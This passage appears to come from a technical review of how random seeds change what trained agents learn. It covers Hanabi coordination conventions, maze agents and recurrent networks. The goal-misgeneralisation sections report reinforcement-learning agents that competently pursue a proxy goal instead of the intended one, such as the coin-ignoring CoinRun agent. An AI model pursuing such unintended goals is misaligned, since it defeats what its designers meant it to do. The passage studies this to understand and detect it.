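SmolVLA starts from pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the data and the random noise used in training. No seed was consistently better or worse across the five amounts of data, so there was nothing special about the seed whose policy always started moving when trained on 200 demonstrations. But the differences between seeds did show that the demonstrations had not determined how long an arm at rest should wait before moving.

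### When to average over seeds

Among the peg policies, chance alone may determine which runs learn to drop the peg, but the strategy can succeed only if the simulator allows it. Finding it in even one successful seed therefore shows that the simulator failed to rule it out. (The policy is still trying to insert the peg, so this is not goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.) Not finding a strategy is much weaker evidence that the simulator rules it out. If 10% of runs learn it, five seeds will all miss it 59% of the time, and an engineer needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

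Many researchers treat variation between seeds as a nuisance to average out. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that train robots partly on human demonstrations, repeats selected experiments with different initial weights and reports the mean and standard deviation to check that differences between methods are not due to randomness in training. This is the right approach for comparing methods, because one lucky seed can make the worse method look better.

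Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, show how much this matters in medical imaging. When comparing methods A and B, they add the variance between seeds to the usual squared standard error:

SE² = SE²(test) + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. A larger test set reduces only the first term. If both δs are one percentage point, even an unlimited test set leaves a standard error of 1.4 points. A one-point lead would then have about a 24% chance of belonging to the worse method. Averaging ten seeds for each method would cut the standard error to 0.45 points and the chance of error to about 1%.

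An average is less useful to someone who will train one policy and put it on a robot. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents from 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, 30% of runs failed on a pendulum swing-up task. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the mean, but the next run would be just as likely to fail. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, which does not shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

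## Game partners that cannot cooperate across training runs

Robot policies from different seeds behaved differently when the test conditions changed. A new partner in a cooperative game can also reveal differences between seeds, even if that partner is the same program trained from another seed. Most of the agents below use reinforcement learning, and both players in a game always receive the same reward.

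### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself. Training run i produces a policy aᵢ for the first player and a policy bᵢ for the second. Let J(a, b) be the expected return when a and b play together. For S runs,

average self-play = (1/S) Σ J(aᵢ, bᵢ)

average cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(aᵢ, bⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

Cross-play pairs players from different training runs. The gap between their average score and the average for players from the same run measures how much a policy's success depends on having a partner from its own run.

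The gap can be very large in Hanabi, a card game with five colours and five ranks. The players build one stack per colour in rank order and score a point per card, up to 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, and they have a limited supply of hints, each pointing out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends after they play three cards out of order.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents with SAD, a self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card", though either code works well when both players use it.

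### Nine good levers and a worse one

Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a much simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and one is worth 0.9.

In a game where two players score only if they choose the same lever, nine levers are worth 1.0 and a tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine better levers and score 1.0 with their own partner. Partners from separate runs match about one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. A player who cannot rely on arbitrary labels should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both players can identify from the rewards alone. If all ten levers were worth 1.0, partners from separate runs could expect only 0.1, so making one lever slightly worse lets them score nine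 times as much.

This advice assumes that the partner reasons in the same way. As Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, an agent that expects to meet ordinary self-play agents should pick at random among the nine, because self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever and choosing it would earn nothing. Both papers study zero-shot coordination, which assumes that both designers train their agents to play with strangers and can agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on what the agents will do.

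Reordering the nine better levers leaves the game unchanged, so any such reordering is a task symmetry. These symmetries turn the convention "both pull lever 3" into nine equally good conventions, one for each of these levers. The task determines the set of conventions, and the seed determines which one a run learns. This choice accounts for log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of variation between runs.

Cross-play also depends on how evenly the runs are spread over the conventions. If a fraction qₖ of runs learns convention k, two random runs share a convention with probability Σ qₖ². With nine equally common conventions, this probability is 1/9. A program that always chose the first of the tied levers, as in the nine-square example, would raise cross-play to 1.0, but only if the designers had listed the levers in the same order.

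### How Other-Play works

Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(a, b). Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, relabels the partner's policy at random and maximises the average result:

J_OP(a, b) = E[J(a, φ(b))],

where φ is a random draw from the set of task symmetries, each equally likely. In the lever game, suppose both players learn to pull one of the 1.0 levers. The relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine with equal probability, so the Other-Play score is 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so that choice keeps its full score of 0.9 and wins.

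It takes three steps to show that relabelling one's own partner is a fair substitute for meeting a stranger:

1. Relabelling both players by the same symmetry ψ does not change the return, so J(a, φ(b)) = J(ψ(a), ψφ(b)).
2. When φ is a uniform random draw from the symmetries, so is ψφ, whatever ψ is, because applying ψ to every member of the set only reorders it.
3. Averaging over random ψ as well therefore gives J_OP(a, b) = E[J(ψ(a), χ(b))], where ψ and χ are independent draws.

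The Other-Play score is thus the expected score of two players who have learned the same kind of solution but chosen their labels independently.

The training program gives each player its own random relabelling of the game in every episode, based on the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. One player's red may be the other's blue, so the players cannot give each colour a private meaning.

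### Results with other agents and with people

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods included an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of the agent's cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Method | Average self-play | Average cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
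| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, so you can't predict the differences in cross-play from them. The auxiliary task helped slightly more than Other-Play, although it doesn't use symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals.

These agents differed in network design as well as seed. Each group of 12 had four designs with three seeds each. With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly across seeds, while those with larger networks developed more varied strategies and did worse in cross-play.

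The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, with standard errors of about 1.2. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. Two people played each deck, one with each bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004). The self-play bot came from an earlier project, so Other-Play may not be the only reason for the difference.

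The self-play bot averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed. Agents from different seeds can therefore play well with each other and still be poor partners for people.

### Removing the choice with randomness

Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that entropy regularisation, a standard training setting, can sometimes serve the same purpose without such a list. Entropy regularisation gives a bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out, and a coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative game in which each player sees only part of the state.

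In one example, two players choose among three actions. They receive 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, −2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2, and 1 if either chooses action 3. Self-play settles on action 1 or action 2, depending on the seed, so pairs from different runs average 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while action 3 earns 1. A large enough bonus for randomness keeps both players close to random, so they learn to prefer action 3. In the experiments, this began at an α between 1.0 and 1.2. After training, the players always take their most probable action.

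Forkel and colleagues proved that every such game has a finite threshold for α above which training reaches the same policy from any initial weights. That policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered the noisy, finite steps of real training, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now state it as a conjecture.

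The method worked very well in Hanabi. The table shows results from four seeds per setting for IPPO, in which each player learns with PPO.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, α = 0.05 | Cross-play, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

The game's rules and symmetries were the same in both settings. With three players, increasing α lowered the self-play score by 0.28 points and raised the cross-play score by more than 20. Hanabi allows many incompatible conventions, but whether different seeds learn incompatible ones also depends on the training method.

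The policy that survives above the threshold can be a poor one. In the lever game, if a partner pulls levers at random, each 1.0 lever is worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever is worth 0.09. A large entropy bonus would therefore lead both players to rank the nine 1.0 levers equally and above the 0.9 lever, so their chance of matching would still be 1/9. If they choose among the nine at random, they also score 0.11 with the partners they trained with, so the gap between self-play and cross-play disappears but cooperation does not improve. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only with values of α so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

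### Different implementations of the same method

Two laboratories that agree on a method will still write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences cause more failures than a change of seed does. They used Other-Play, with IPPO as the base algorithm, to train agents to play Yokai. They started from three types of network and two entropy coefficients, then varied details such as the initial weights, the learning rate schedule, the number of layers and the discount factor.

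This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 implementations with an average self-play score below 5, because incompetent players would fail together whatever their conventions. For the other 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within implementations (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across them (4.75 to 4.94). There is no sign that changing the implementation lowered cross-play scores more than changing the seed did, though the data cannot rule out a difference of perhaps 0.3 points.

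*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for Other-Play on a nine-card version of Yokai, with 6.6 points in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play. These scores do not mean that the agents cooperated well. Much of the incompatibility already appears between agents trained by the same program with different seeds.

Wolski and colleagues also observed that cross-play scores tend to be multimodal, clustering around several values. If half the runs learned one convention and half another, about half the pairs would do well and half badly, and the average would describe neither group. An experiment with only a few seeds could miss a cluster. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest.

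The study covers only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. One team chose all the variations, mostly from a list of details already known to affect PPO. Independent laboratories might differ in more ways than these variations cover.

### Conventions that known symmetries do not explain

Other-Play can remove only conventions that change under the symmetries it is given. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats all colours alike, so permuting them does not change it.

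Another convention is whether to hint by colour or by rank. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021), Other-Play agents almost always pointed out a playable card by its rank. They averaged 21.77 in cross-play with each other, but only 4.05 with a bot trained to use colour hints for the same purpose and 8.55 with a bot trained to imitate human players from about 209,000 online games. Swapping colour and rank is not a task symmetry, because ranks have an order and colours do not. The seed does not explain the convention either, because runs with different seeds shared it. Cross-play between seeds could not have revealed it, because a shared convention causes failures only with partners from outside those runs.

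Even with a complete list of a game's symmetries, Other-Play can have more than one optimal policy. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds, in which players earn 1 for matching and lose 1 for not matching, and see each other's first choice before the second round. Strangers can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Either rule gives an expected return of 0.5 and is optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected return falls to −0.5. In the experiments, separate runs learned the two rules about equally often.

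Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a shared tie-breaking function that ranks the candidate policies. They considered the fix unsatisfactory because agreeing on an arbitrary function also means agreeing on a convention in advance. A preference for simple rules might justify repeating, but some ties have no natural answer of this kind.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the known symmetries with a wider class that agents learn. These relabellings must turn good policies into other good policies, but they may change the task. For example, suppose two players can agree on an action that scores a point immediately, or on another that leads to the same total by a different path. Swapping the actions is not a task symmetry, because it changes what happens next, but players who trained separately still face two equally good conventions.

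In Hanabi, plain IPPO agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. The median pair scored 0.12, so a few compatible pairs account for most of the average. Other-Play raised the average to 8.61 with all 120 colour permutations and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings, while self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout. Many of the incompatible conventions in these runs therefore involved more than the names of the colours.

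The same method was much less successful in Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. It raised average cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two shrank mainly because the agents got much worse at playing with the partners they had trained with.

In *OvercookedV2* (2025), many agents seem to have failed in cross-play because a new partner led them into situations they had never seen, which may have little to do with what signals mean. In two layouts of the original cooking game, self-play agents from separate runs cooperated almost as well as agents from the same run, but in other layouts some pairs failed completely. Training on a wider range of states almost closed the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs in one of these other layouts and removed the complete failures in two more.

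Cui and colleagues found similar evidence in Hanabi. They trained a series of agents, each to play well with the one before it, starting from a partner that acted at random. When they trained the agents one after another, the last agent lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with its training partner and in about 20% with equivalent partners from other runs. In more than 90% of these losses, the network predicted a positive return for the move that ended the game and negative returns for the safe alternatives. When they trained all the agents at the same time, each agent's partner kept changing, and the loss rate with partners from other runs fell to 0.6%.

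### Partners that share background knowledge

People often coordinate by using knowledge from outside the game. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City should try to meet. People can find a common answer because they know which places are famous, but this information is not in the pay-offs. The lever game excludes this kind of knowledge by design.

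Language models may already have some of what they need to cooperate with independently written partners. Chirra and colleagues gave each model a description of a game and asked it to write a program that would cooperate with such partners. The model could test and revise its program only in self-play, and it was given no list of symmetries. The researchers repeated this six times with each model, and the runs shared no memory.

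In nine-card Yokai, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, and those written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0 in both. On one layout of Overcooked V2, plain self-play agents scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 134 in both. In Hanabi, though, the models' programs scored lower than the best trained agents in both self-play and cross-play.

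These runs differ less than ordinary training runs because each starts from the same finished language model and only the sampled output varies. Some agreement is therefore unsurprising. But programs written by different families of models were also compatible, so identical weights cannot fully explain the agreement. The models may share assumptions about what a sensible partner would do, or the instruction to plan for strangers may have led them to avoid arbitrary signals. An experiment that removed this instruction but changed nothing else would help distinguish these explanations.

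## Maze agents that learn different goals from the same reward

The Hanabi agents all tried to score the same points, but they failed when they played together because their signals differed. Separate training runs can also produce agents that pursue different goals. Two agents trained on the same reward may navigate a new maze equally well, but one goes to a green line and the other to a yellow gem. All the agents in this section were trained with reinforcement learning.

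### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

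To distinguish this from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. The average likelihood of the path under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices,

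where η is the prior probability of each R or d. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The researchers tried this on artificial paths across a grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was only 0.07. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, the definition leaves open how low the reward has to be.

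*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that covers any learning system. The system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, but it need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. In the paper's account, the random seed and the network's built-in tendencies both influence which of several equally good functions the network learns.

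In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when such levels are too rare to help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a proxy goal coincide except in a share α of the training levels, where only the intended goal is rewarded. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, this policy is in the Rashomon set, and its training score is not enough to rule it out.

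In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and agents trained in the standard way kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, 1% was enough. 1% was also enough in the first maze with methods that train more often on levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible, which tend to be the rare informative levels.

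### A yellow line in a small maze

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, α was zero. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials it chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to go to lines. During training, "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across seeds.

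Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether these agents really prefer colour to shape. They first noticed that when the program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent, it erases the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the original line.

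Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. The maze was always five squares by five and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The lines and gems had pure colours and stayed visible after shrinking. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

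They measured two things for each agent, usually in the same 1,000 new mazes:

- **Capability** is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach an object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps and a random one about 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and gets stuck for 500 in the rest averages about 200, but the researchers rarely saw this.
- **Preference** is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. An agent on its way to one object may step on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers paired the yellow line with an invisible object, and agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference and 20% as a full preference for the other object.

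With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. This is much more precise than an estimate from ten tests per policy, as in the robot-arm study, so large differences between these agents are not due to luck in testing.

The first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. An experiment with only a handful of seeds could easily have included none of these agents without a preference.

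The same 100 agents split much more clearly when choosing between a green line and a yellow gem. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object. The agents had not changed between these tests, so the apparent agreement between seeds in the first test depended on the line being red.

### How a colour channel can look like a preference for colour

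A digital image usually consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 to 255. Pure yellow is 255 in red, 255 in green and 0 in blue, so a network can detect a yellow line using either red or green. Against a black background, the test objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
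| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies only on the green channel goes to the gem because it cannot see the red line. An observer would conclude that the agent prefers colour to shape. If the red line is replaced with a green one, both objects are equally bright in the green channel and differ there only in shape. The agent may now go to the line, and the same observer would conclude that it prefers shape. An agent that relies only on the red channel would do the opposite in both tests.

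Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. They then offered each agent a red line and a green line to find out which channel it used. Roughly as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both channels.

The researchers then used each agent's preference for green over red to predict its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. If the explanation is right, agents that favour the green line should also favour the gem. They did, and a straight-line relationship accounted for 56% of the variance between agents (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75).

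That leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and chance variation in testing is too small to account for much of it. Some of it may arise because the relationship is not linear, but some agents do not fit the explanation. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel should have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned to recognise the line's shape, with a weaker preference for green.

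The explanation is harder to reconcile with an experiment in which another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one channel, so the researchers expected no misgeneralisation. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers do not know why. Both objects are equally visible in the red channel, so seeds must also differ in how they treat the line's shape, the extra green in the yellow line, or both.

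The choice of channel therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. The evidence is entirely behavioural. A more direct test would set one channel of the image to zero and see which agents can no longer find the yellow line.

### What sets the odds, and what the seed changes

The task's background also affected how often training produced each type of solution, even though the network, learning algorithm and reward stayed the same. The agents behaved very differently towards red and green lines with textured backgrounds, but much more similarly with black ones. The textures are not equally bright in all three channels, so they probably make the yellow line easier to detect in some channels than in others.

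A symmetry helps to explain the roughly even split on black. Swapping the red and green channels leaves a yellow line yellow and a black background black. If the swap also left the walls and the mouse (the agent's figure in the maze) unchanged, it would be a task symmetry. Since the initial weights for every colour channel usually come from the same distribution, training would then be exactly as likely to produce an agent that favours red as one that favours green. But the symmetry is only approximate. Agents that preferred the red line took somewhat longer to reach an object, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the walls or the mouse caused this difference.

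The image format makes red and green separate options for an agent to learn, and the background affects how likely each is. The seed determines which one a given run learns. If the format had stored yellow as a single number, this choice would not have existed.

In these experiments, however, the seed determined both the network's initial weights and the mazes the agent trained on. An agent could have come to rely on green because of its initial weights, its early mazes or both, so the results do not show that initial weights alone can change an agent's goal. One could separate the two effects by training an agent on every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten sets of mazes, which would take 100 runs, the same number as the original experiment. If agents with the same initial weights tended to favour the same channel whatever mazes they trained on, the weights would be responsible.

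### One agent in 512

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can learn to solve the task in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for outliers.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. In the original experiment, agents normally chose the object of the familiar colour. Here the gem had the familiar colour, but the yellow line was still visible in two of the three colour channels. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines visible in only one channel. Two other agents treated white and yellow lines alike, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

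Ten seeds would probably have revealed none of this. If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance that n seeds all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/512 and n = 10, this is (511/512)¹⁰, or about 98%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an experimenter needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(511/512) ≈ 1,530 seeds.

This would take about 1,000 hours on one graphics processor in the small maze, and about seven years in the original maze, where each run takes 40 hours.

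The same calculation shows how little one can conclude from not seeing an event in a sample. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, recommends Hanley's 1983 "rule of three". If none of n patients has a complication, one can be 95% confident that the true complication rate is at most 3/n. So if 100 seeds all behave well, up to 3% of seeds could still behave badly. The rule is only approximate for small samples, and for ten seeds the exact limit is about 26%.

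One case in 512 also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. These figures may be too high, because the researchers did not choose the behaviour in advance. They examined many measures and reported the oddities they found. If there were ten possible oddities, each with a true rate of 1 in 5,120, an experimenter with 512 agents would expect to see about one of them, and would then estimate its rate at ten times the true value. Testing an independent set of agents for the same behaviour would give a fairer estimate.

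The outliers have different explanations. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers attributed this to chance in testing. Agent-439's strong preference is much too large to be due to chance in testing.

Training agents with more seeds helps only if the tests can reveal how their behaviour differs. Agent-439 might have looked ordinary if no test maze had contained both a white gem and a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with another seed.

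### How far training history predicts an agent's goals

An agent's goal can depend on its seed without being mostly random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how goals depend on what an agent was trained to reach. Their agents learned to find an object in an eight-by-eight maze, and some were then trained on another object in a second stage. The objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses or rings in red, blue or black. Some mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

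The preferences of each agent were largely coherent. Brown and Young gave every object a score V, as in chess ratings, and predicted that an agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

They fitted an agent's scores to three quarters of its object pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of pairs. Such scores could not fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Agent-8894 also had a coherent order of preference, but agents with other seeds had different ones, so coherence within one agent does not imply agreement between seeds.

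Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow-line experiment had seemed to show, but this depended on the features involved. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The two studies used different networks and images, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

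Agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second goal that had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agents' final preferences considerably, an example of path dependence.

Brown and Young built a small model to predict preferences from the training history alone. It represents an agent by a vector w of ten numbers and gives an object with features φ the value φ · Sw, where the matrix S describes how readily agents learn each feature. Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. If w starts at zero, training on a goal with features φ gives an object with features φ′ a value proportional to φ′ · SSᵀφ.

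The fitted values show the same difference between the cross and the diamond. After training on a red cross, the relative values are about 8.5 for the cross shape and 4.1 for red. After training on a red diamond, they are 3.9 for the diamond shape and 4.9 for red.

The researchers tested the model on agents whose training histories they had not used to fit it. Its predictions of these agents' choices had an average error of 0.153, on a measure where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.368. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.155, so order made little difference overall, although it had a large effect for some pairs of goals.

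Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they could not measure the effect of the seed directly, but their results give a rough idea of its size. When they fitted the value of each feature separately for every agent, which captures any effect of the seed on those values, the error was 0.125. The model that used only training history achieved about 88% of the improvement over random guessing that these separate fits did. The remaining 12% includes the effect of the seed on the feature values and the model's own mistakes. This is an average over 276 pairs of objects, so the seed may still determine what an agent does with a particular pair, as it did with the green line and the yellow gem.

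## Recurrent networks that grow more alike as tasks get harder

The maze agents could find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and separate runs came to rely on different ones. If the agents had also had to avoid pure red and pure green lines, they would have needed both channels, and this difference between runs would probably have disappeared. More generally, harder tasks might leave fewer ways to succeed, which would make separately trained networks more alike.

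Researchers have tested this idea on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes its input one time step at a time, and at each step it also receives its own activity from the previous step, which lets it remember earlier inputs. Unlike the maze agents, most of the networks in this section were trained with supervised learning.

### The contravariance principle

Artificial networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs, using no neural data, can also predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that this happens because recognising objects is so hard that any system that does it well has to work in much the same way, whether it evolved or was trained. They generalise this as the contravariance principle, which states that the harder the task, the smaller the set of solutions.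 The principle is a version of the universality hypothesis, the claim that networks trained separately on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, but makes the similarity depend on how hard the task is.

They illustrate the principle with two tasks: telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, and sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. Far more kinds of network can do the first than the second.

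Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore cannot have more solutions than B. They accept that this makes the principle a tautology, but offer it as a heuristic for designing experiments. A neuroscientist who wants a network that resembles a brain should train it on a difficult, realistic task, because a simplified task may have many solutions with little in common. They also warn that a structure can be widespread for other reasons, such as a shared evolutionary history.

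The tautology is more about how many solutions a task has than how similar they are. Suppose an easy task has ten solutions, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. Two solutions picked at random will differ substantially 20% of the time. If a harder task rules out eight of the nine similar ones, the two that remain will be very different. Training may also find some solutions far more often than others. We therefore need experiments to find out whether separately trained networks become more alike on harder tasks.

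### 3,400 networks on four tasks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran the largest test so far of the principle in recurrent networks. They use "solution degeneracy" for the spread of different solutions among networks trained to equal performance on one task. Their networks follow the rule

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

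where hₜ is the activity of the hidden units at time t, xₜ is the input, W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. Most networks had 128 hidden units. The researchers made each of four tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs.

| Task | What the network has to do | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Remember whether the last pulse on each channel was +1 or −1 | 8, 16 or 32 channels instead of 3 |
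| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses, 5 to 20 steps apart, was larger | More pairs of pulses at once |
| Sine wave | Produce a wave of the requested frequency | More waves at once |
| Path integration | Track a position from speed and direction | Three dimensions instead of two |

They trained 50 networks from different random initial weights in each of 68 conditions, 3,400 in total. To make the networks in a condition equally good, they stopped training shortly after the loss fell below a threshold fixed for each task. Within a condition, the standard deviation of the final losses was between 1% and 18% of the mean. These differences are small in absolute terms, since the average loss had fallen to less than 2% of its initial value. The differences in loss also did not follow the same pattern as the differences between solutions.

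### Measuring behaviour, dynamics and weights

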